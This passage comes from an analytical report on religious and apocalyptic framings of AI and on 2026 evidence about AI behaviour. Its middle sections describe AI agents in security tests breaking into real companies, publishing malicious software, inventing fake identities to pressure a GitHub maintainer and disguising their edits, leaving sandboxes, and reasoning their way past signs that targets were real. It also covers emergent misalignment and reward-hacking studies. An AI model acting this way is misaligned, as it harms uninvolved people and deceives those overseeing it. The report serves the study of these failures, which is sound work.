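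Geraci also looks at Japan, where the Shinto tradition finds spiritual power in objects as well as people. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals when the machines arrived at a factory. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. On Geraci's account, the Japanese welcome robots into the present world and do not need them to bring a new one. This supports the claim that religion shapes what people expect from machines, but Japan is only one country, and Geraci acknowledged in 2010 that nobody knew how other traditions, such as India's, would affect those expectations. Ali's *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* adds that Geraci discusses religion without its connection to race.

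Geraci thinks the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil, which he does not claim to have refuted, matter whether or not they are plausible, because they affect public expectations and research funding. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and 30 per cent of the robotics enthusiasts in a survey by Geraci had read at least one book of this kind. But Geraci is too quick to find influence. He counts a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum as proof of the movement's growing significance, even though most of the contributors thought the Singularity was far off or impossible.

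### The Rapture of the Nerds

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when Christ will suddenly take all true believers up into the air. Critics of the Singularity often call it "the Rapture of the Nerds". Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) contains a version of the phrase, and the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used it as the title of a comic novel in 2012.

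Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, takes the comparison seriously, using modern Christian bestsellers rather than ancient texts. In 1970 the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey argued that the founding of Israel in 1948 had started a countdown to the end times, whose events could all happen within about forty years. Believers would get bodies that never age or hurt. Like Lindsey, Kurzweil expects the change within a generation and divides the future into stages. He also mentions a speculation that advanced civilisations create a new universe and leave this one, which reminds Cole-Turner of Lindsey's Rapture. However, Lindsey stresses that believers will rise without help from science or rockets, while Kurzweil relies entirely on technology.

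Lindsey also says who will be left behind, and Kurzweil's critics ask who would be left behind in his future. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, complains that Kurzweil and the technology billionaires never explain who will get to become immortal. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, expects that only people who can afford the technology will be saved. These are good questions about money and power, whether or not the Singularity resembles the Book of Revelation.

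Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, from about 2014, calls the Singularity "the rapture for nerds" and describes belief in it as faith. It compares Vinge, who cites a science-fiction story in support of his forecast, to a prophet quoting scripture. Its better argument is that earlier predictions about AI failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Five years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted human-level AI in three to eight years. The article also quotes Naam, who said that engineers were only building better specialised systems and were not moving towards general AI. That was a reasonable description of chess computers, but a single language model can now write a poem, explain a chess opening and repair a computer program. Naam's claim could be tested, and the evidence has gone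 against it, which would be harder to notice for someone who had dismissed the opposing view as faith.

Advocates have answered the joke in different ways. A blogger who writes as Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calls the Singularity "the opposite of religion" because it depends on confidence in human skill, not on supernatural powers. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agrees that it is not a religion but thinks it is compatible with religious views. The first answer is hard to defend because Kurzweil has described his own work as a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. Doctorow, introducing an interview with Kurzweil in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, says he is unsure "whether the Singularity is a technical belief system or a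 spiritual one".

### Faith, proof and immortality

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) includes two chapters, with replies, on whether belief in the Singularity is a kind of faith. In the first, Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors place the Singularity in a class of events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time. Their main examples of such events are the miracles of the Christian creeds. They conclude that neither strict proof nor good evidence from observation supports belief in the Singularity, and so they call believers "fideists", people who believe on faith. They do not say that the Singularity won't happen.

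They attack the proof through Chalmers's first premise, that people will build human-level AI. The premise would be false if the human mind were a more powerful kind of computer than any that engineers can build, perhaps one that can complete infinitely many steps. Nobody can completely rule this out, so the premise is not certain, but neither is any other forecast about the world. The transhumanist Michael Anissimov replied that decades of cognitive science give no reason to think brains have such powers.

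Vinge answered that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics. He thought people should instead prepare several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. Bringsjord and colleagues had proposed such a sign, a program that could write other programs when given a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge thought the software of 2012 might already be able to do this, and language models now do it routinely. The two sides could therefore agree on evidence to look for, although this result doesn't show that a Singularity is coming.

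The charge that the observational evidence is poor is more serious. But it raises the same question that Chalmers and Thorstad dispute, whether gains in intelligence would continue, and the comparison with miracles does not help to answer it. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable one day. That event is also weighty, unseen and distant, but they do not believe in it on faith.

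In the second chapter, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticises the promise that people will live for ever as software. She draws parallels with religious doctrines of resurrection and asks whether an uploaded copy would be the same person. If a machine made two copies of Anna's mind and each copy were Anna, the copies would also be the same person as each other, yet they could live in different cities and quarrel. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen replied that the religious parallels were convincing but the puzzle about copies was nitpicking. In his view, a person survives through the continuity of a body and a personality, and replacing the body's parts gradually might preserve that continuity.

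Proudfoot also suggests that fear of death explains the appeal of such promises, but notes that this doesn't falsify the Singularity hypothesis. Her chapter doesn't challenge Good's version of the hypothesis, since that version doesn't require uploading.

### Takeover scenarios in policy debate

Geraci, Cole-Turner and Proudfoot write mostly about hopes, but Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in the journal *AI and Ethics*, find something similar in academic writing about machine takeover. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic publications for work on AI and human extinction, then narrowed the 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

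They conclude that much of this literature treats general AI, or even conscious machines, as inevitable, at times with "quasi-messianic" conviction. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. They think exact probabilities make such forecasts look more scientific than they are. They also found that almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics.

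Bareis and colleagues worry about this belief because politicians are taking it seriously. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. A California bill that the governor later vetoed would have required safety tests to prevent catastrophes from models that did not yet exist. Bareis and colleagues would prefer governments to give their limited attention to present problems, including the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

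Their complaint about chips and investment is fair, since the models of self-improvement show how much depends on computing power. The description "quasi-messianic" is harder to assess, because they do not report how many of the 81 papers fit it. They also selected papers mainly about existential risk, whose authors would be expected to take the risk seriously, and they acknowledge that critics may publish elsewhere. Their account of American politics is less careful, because it names the investor Marc Andreessen among those whose connections helped bring the fear of AI catastrophe into policymaking. Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* compares the people who hold that fear to an apocalyptic cult.

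Thelot goes much further, inferring from the resemblance to religion that warnings about AI matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The essay divides end-of-the-world prophecies into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about AI fit these stages if job losses are the suffering and the researchers who make AI safe are the rescuers.

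One of Thelot's own examples shows that this doesn't follow. To illustrate the rescue stage, Thelot imagines scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers discovered a real asteroid heading for Earth, their warning would fit the scheme very well, and governments would still have to divert it.

### Hopeful and fearful apocalypses

All these critics use the language of apocalypse, but they apply it to writers who want opposite things. *The Singularity Is Near* and *The Terminator* are both apocalyptic, but in Kurzweil's books technology rescues people from the limits of the body, while in a robot-uprising story people need to escape from the technology. In *The Terminator*, Skynet ends the present world with a nuclear war, and the survivors fight its machines in the ruins.

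A text can also express fear of machines without being apocalyptic. The treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* describes people becoming dependent on machines so gradually that no generation sees the world end. Vinge's essay announces the end of the human era but leaves open whether that would be welcome. Some novels are harder to classify. Geraci describes one by Stross in which selfish machines use uploaded human minds as currency, and one by Doctorow in which a murder is part of a plot to turn Disneyland's mechanical attractions into virtual reality. In both, the great change has already happened and has brought new problems, but neither is a simple story of robots against people.

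Kurzweil plainly isn't technophobic, even if a critic shows that he writes like a prophet. The apocalyptic form of *The Terminator* doesn't make it technophobic either, since we can't learn how dangerous machines really are by comparing plots.

### Can a resemblance count against a forecast?

In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea, partly because it resembled Genesis. Later observations supported Lemaître's basic claim that the universe had expanded from a very dense early state. The origin of an idea can be a reason to check it more carefully, but the check must be based on something other than the origin.

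A better version of the argument from religion relies on the poor record of earlier prophets. Geraci remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books have seldom produced apocalyptic outcomes, and Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. This record is a good reason to start out sceptical. But Lindsey calculated from the Bible and Kurzweil from the price of computing, so Lindsey's failure is little evidence of whether Kurzweil's method works. Any list of predicted human extinctions is also bound to consist of failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

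People can check a forecast with a date in it. Lindsey's forty years ended in about 1988. The evangelist Harold Camping announced that the world would end on 21 May 2011, and when it didn't, he moved the date to October. Davis compares this with predictions of human-level AI, which researchers have repeatedly postponed since the 1940s. That criticism is fair to the field as a whole but not to Kurzweil, who kept the same two dates for almost twenty years. Vinge's forecast runs to 2030, and he can't revise it because he died in 2024.

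A predicted date is useful only if people agree on what has to happen by then. Cole-Turner points out that Christians have long held that the transformation of the world began with the resurrection of Christ but is not yet complete. Altman's statement that the takeoff has started is similar, because ordinary life can continue unchanged without contradicting it. Kurzweil's prediction that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029 is much easier to test, because a sceptic can name a task and see whether AI can do it.

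The comparison also depends on which authors a critic chooses. Geraci relies mainly on Moravec and Kurzweil, who promise new bodies and eternal life. Kevin Warwick, an engineer Geraci also cites, expects people to add computers to their brains instead of leaving their bodies. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion includes no contempt for the body or promise of resurrection, so it would fail most of Geraci's tests. Geraci also doesn't compare his authors with popular writers on other subjects, such as medicine or space travel, who may make similar promises of a transformed future.

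Within these limits, comparing texts can help explain where an author's images came from and why they appeal to readers, and can also draw attention to claims that the author's evidence does not support. Kurzweil's graph of computing speed does not depend on his book's passages about the resurrected dead and the awakening universe, and neither do Modis's objections to the graph.

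## Hostile or indifferent: what AI systems have done in tests and accidents

When Eden wrote in 2016 that dangerous machines would be indifferent to people rather than hostile, no AI system could do much harm on its own, so the claim rested on argument alone. In 2026, AI agents taking security tests broke into the computers of companies unconnected to the tests. Investigators have transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which they can check for signs of hatred, indifference or something else.

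### Four break-ins during security tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents, each involving a different version of its model Claude. An outside testing company had given the model a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice network to retrieve secret data. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a configuration error had left it connected to the internet, and each version eventually attacked real systems.

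Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

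In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes, because a simulated employee was due to install a package of that name. It first spent more than a thousand steps trying to open the necessary account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently run by security companies that check new software. One leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

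On 30 July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real, and were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases, and no goal beyond the exercise.

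The best evidence of bias comes from an experiment on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. It could therefore recognise the real internet but mostly failed to do so while it had a task to finish.

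Anthropic also reran the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of reruns.

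Google and Meta have reported similar incidents. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports Meta's explanation that Irregular, an independent testing company, had mistakenly left internet access open. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that, until September, Google was one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse. Its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. In one run, it guessed passwords until it got in. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that Google doesn't consider the model's behaviour misaligned.

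Google may be right, since a developer would want a model to stop. But Anthropic said something similar about its own models in July and changed its mind after examining the transcripts more closely. Neither Google nor Meta has given outsiders enough detail to judge whether its model also ignored signs that the target was real.

### Fake identities on GitHub

The finding that the models concealed nothing applies only to those four incidents. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found worse behaviour in its own tests. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one run, and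 Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. In another run, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

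The maintainer would have found this hard to tell from malice, but AISI describes the deception as a by-product of the task. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. It kept looking for ways to solve a very hard problem, and some of the ways it found involved lying to people. In several runs, a faulty prompt had also made the problem look impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior, because the model did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the problem as intended.

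### Recklessness compared with indifference

Nothing in these reports suggests that a model hated anyone or wanted to rule, so Eden's prediction fits the incidents much better than *The Terminator* does. Mythos 5 looked for money to help it finish the exercise, which is a small example of what Omohundro expected. But there is no sign of the self-preservation he expected of a chess robot, and Claude Opus 4.6 even tried to abandon its task.

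Pure indifference does not fit very well either. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to ask whether the people in its way were real. Mythos 5 raised the question repeatedly, and its bad answers nearly always allowed it to continue. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls this "motivated reasoning". It lists 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers use such tools.

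The closest human comparison may be a builder who is behind schedule and convinces himself there are no pipes in the wall he is about to knock through. He wants to finish the job more than he wants to check, even though he doesn't want a flood.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested how much information it would take to stop Mythos 5 from attacking. They restarted the GitHub run in a simulation, from a summary of the model's work so far, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 statements, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every rerun. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

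This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement was enough. The difference may be due to position, since Anthropic put its statement directly before the model's next step, whereas AISI's additions were part of a long summary. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the rules stopped Mythos 5 at once in 90 per cent of reruns if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent if the model had taken three more steps since reading it.

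Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave in other runs for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
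| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mainly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might try. This reasoning is the closest example in the data to Eden's indifference. The models that cited rules or harm are harder to interpret because the category combines two motives. A model may stop because an attack would break the rules of the exercise, without giving any weight to the person it would hurt.

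Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it now calls one training decision a mistake. It had prepared exercises that were impossible to complete honestly and that rewarded the model for giving up. Some weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found a version trained without them more usable, so Anthropic released that version. A later comparison scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. If leaving out the exercises contributed to the recklessness, then it came partly from an ordinary commercial preference for a tool that gets things done.

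### Hostility learned from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that something very like malice could appear in a language model by accident. Eden had argued against expecting malice because nobody would build it into a machine and it would not appear by itself. Betley's team took language models that had already had safety training, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained them further on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without disclosing them. The examples expressed no opinion about human beings.

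The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did. Some of the answers said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational.

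The educational version did not make the models hostile, which suggests that flawed code alone was not the cause. The two versions implied different kinds of assistant. An assistant who supplies flawed code for a lesson is helpful, while one who slips it into a stranger's program is careless or malicious. The models apparently learned the assistant's character along with the code, then answered questions on other subjects as that character would.

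Other researchers have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and at rates of up to 40 per cent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from researchers at OpenAI, describes a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger as a model became misaligned. In ordinary text, this pattern was strongest in quotations from morally questionable characters.

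This could explain hostile machines without assuming that they spontaneously develop emotions. A language model learns to continue human writing, which is full of tyrants, murderers and rebellious robots, so it learns how they talk. Later training teaches it to speak as a helpful assistant, but it can still speak as those other characters. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to an erosion of that later safety training. On either account the hostility comes from human writing, so Eden and Pinker are right that it is human in origin but wrong if they conclude that machines will not have it. An AI agent with access to a computer can do what a hostile character would do, even if it hates no one.

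So far, the evidence is mostly about the text that models produce. A model that writes in one answer that AI should enslave humans has not made a plan, and it may give ordinary advice in the next four. None of the break-ins of 2026 resembled this behaviour, as the models involved wrote about the exercise and how to finish it rather than about human wickedness.

### Stories about AI in the training data

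If models learn characters from text, the characters called "AI" in that text may matter most. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. One model read ordinary web text. Another read text with most discussion of AI removed, including unflattering mentions of fictional machines such as HAL. The other two read the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Some of these documents were written as news reports or research papers, and others as science fiction or film plots.

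Each model then answered 4,174 questions in the role of an AI assistant. Every question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Tice and colleagues had written artificial documents to match only some of the questions, so that they could check whether the effect carried over to new situations.

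| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. The bad examples had a small effect that disappeared on the held-back questions. With two options, a model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. Small models trained on ordinary text may have no firm idea of how an AI assistant should behave, and good examples may give them one. Removing the discussion of AI also helped, but this removed general commentary as well as the villains, so the result does not show how much harm the villains do.

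Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, of the kind that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given good examples. The model given extra bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. This result counts against any simple claim that stories about evil machines make AI models behave badly. Perhaps it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it has learned to recognise.

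Caution is also warranted because Tice and colleagues could train each version only once, and their models are far smaller than commercial ones. The good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment. In the tests, models chose between two written options, which is very different from working alone on a computer for a day.

Tice and colleagues designed the misaligned options, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, to be useful for many different goals, so the questions also measured something other than hatred. Omohundro derived these same drives from the logic of having a goal. The experiment suggests that a machine could also acquire them by reading a great deal about machines that have them. The danger is the same either way, but better training text might remove it only if the drives came from reading.

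### Artificial tests and ordinary use

All this evidence comes from unusual situations. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained their models on bad examples. In the incidents, testers had asked the models to attack something and switched off the filters that would normally prevent it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and calculates that the filters in its released products would have blocked its three main incidents. It also searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found no other case as serious as the four it had reported.

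The rarity is only partly reassuring, because most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for a break-in. Anthropic's first scan found signs of possible internet access in only 9.2 million of them. Models have also tried to cross boundaries outside security exercises. Anthropic gave its models simulated programming tasks that they could not finish without leaving their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59 per cent of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never tried.

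A sceptic can reply that these tasks were simulated too. A model that suspects nothing is real may behave like a person playing a video game, and its conduct would then be weak evidence of how it treats people. Anthropic found some signs of this behaviour while training Mythos 5. In one exercise, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card after reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The model is usually in a sandbox during training, and it was in this exercise.

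The best answer to this objection is that, in the incidents, Mythos 5 applied the same reasoning to real companies and a real maintainer. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a test is safe only if it can tell tests from reality, and Mythos 5 could not do so reliably. Järviniemi and colleagues add that some models say they are in a simulation even during ordinary use, so they recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said the test is a simulation.

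The answer has limits, because an assistant helping with a tax return has much less reason to suspect a simulation than one in a hacking contest. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside tests. The argument also doesn't apply equally to emergent misalignment, where the artificial part is the training. Tice and colleagues cite later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that found the effect under realistic training conditions. Anthropic has also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to "reward hack", which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. In a simplified simulation of July's attack on Hugging Face, this version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models attacked in any. Training exercises are often flawed by accident, so this danger is more realistic than that of training a model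 on insecure code. However, the model attacked as a means of winning the exercise, which is evidence of recklessness rather than hostility.

Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. In AISI's 100 exercises, Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders' computers far less often than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether the newer models had become more careful with other people's computers or better at recognising tests.

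## What experts and the public believe, and what films change

A small change in a survey question can change the answers a lot. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and it often asks about the same thing in several ways to see how much the wording matters. It also asks about an intelligence explosion and human extinction in separate questions, so a researcher can accept one and reject the other.

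*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round of the survey. The 2,778 participants had all published at one of six leading venues the year before, and most questions went to a random subset of them. Another round followed in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists the results only as coming soon.

### Researchers on the explosion argument

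One question asked respondents how likely they thought it was that a two-step argument was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within less than five years. The 2023 answers come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the 2016 answers come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

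| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 (232 people) | 2023 (299 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Experts are split roughly evenly on whether to expect an intelligence explosion. The spread of their answers barely changed in seven years, even though they came to expect advanced AI sooner. Between 2022 and 2023 alone, the date by which researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. But the question about an intelligence explosion asked respondents to suppose that AI was already doing nearly all the research, so expecting to reach that point sooner gave them little reason to change their views on what would happen afterward.

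The question also covers technology in general, so a respondent who expected a tenfold speed-up only in AI research would have had to answer "unlikely".

Two other groups of about 300 researchers answered questions about what would happen once machines could do every task better than people. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. The researchers thought acceleration was more likely than superintelligence, and that both would probably take more than two years.

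These forecasts deserve some suspicion. When AI Impacts asked about automating all tasks, respondents gave even odds of it happening by 2047. When it asked about automating all occupations, which is nearly the same event, the date moved to 2116. Respondents in 2023 also expected it to be about 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. Three years later, the leading model in TasteVal chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. Choosing experiments is only part of writing a paper, but 19 years now looks much too long.

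### Extinction, loss of control and power

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey also answered one of three questions about catastrophe. One group of 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. A second group estimated the probability of the same outcome within the next 100 years, and their median was also 5 per cent. A third group of 661 people estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the outcome, and their median was 10 per cent.

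The last question comes closest to machine takeover, and its result is odd because inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture. If a few words can affect AI researchers this way, a film might well affect the public, though a survey question can't show that.

None of the three questions separates human extinction from human loss of power, or mentions the machines' goals. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. More than 80 per cent thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

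The survey also quoted Stuart Russell's argument that the main concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but a machine that gives you exactly what you ask for. Russell compares this to the sorcerer's apprentice, the story that Eden recommended. Of 1,322 respondents, 54 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and only 5 per cent said it was not a real problem. So researchers took the danger of a badly chosen goal seriously but had more doubts about machines that seek power. These views are slightly at odds, because Russell's argument includes the premise that a capable system will try to acquire resources. Some respondents presumably accepted the argument without that premise.

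Only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and critics have suggested that worried people were more willing to answer. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the number, but estimates from people who have hardly considered the subject may not be worth much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

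Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were far lower when the graduates first saw the odds of some other rare events. The 5 per cent figure is therefore best read as a sign that a typical researcher would not rule out disaster, and is a very poor measure of the risk itself.

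The organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction asked their audience nearly the same question before it began. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to spend an evening on the subject are a different population, and the event also took place more than two years later, after a lot of progress in AI.

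### Forecasters on speed and upheaval

The clearest separation between fast progress and disaster comes from a very small study. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience of AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting world events. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' 8 per cent. (The doubling that METR later estimated at Anthropic would fall short of this, and METR measured it differently.)

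When the forecasters assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the two groups gave similar estimates, at 20.5 and 18 per cent. They disagreed sharply about the effects on society. Both groups estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. For every event, the experts' median was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to impede such changes.

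Two groups of informed people can hold similar views about how fast AI would improve, yet their estimates of the consequences can differ more than thirtyfold. METR calls the results only suggestive because there were just eighteen participants, and some of the forecasters seem to have understood the acceleration differently. Energy use is also a poor proxy for a takeover.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since put similar questions to a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the American public. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

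| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts think faster progress is more dangerous, mainly because it leaves society less time to adapt, but even in the rapid case the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 10%. People also fear a slow handover of control in which nobody dies, which a count of deaths would not include.

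The panel has underestimated AI progress before. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of fifteen problems.

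### What researchers say when they can explain themselves

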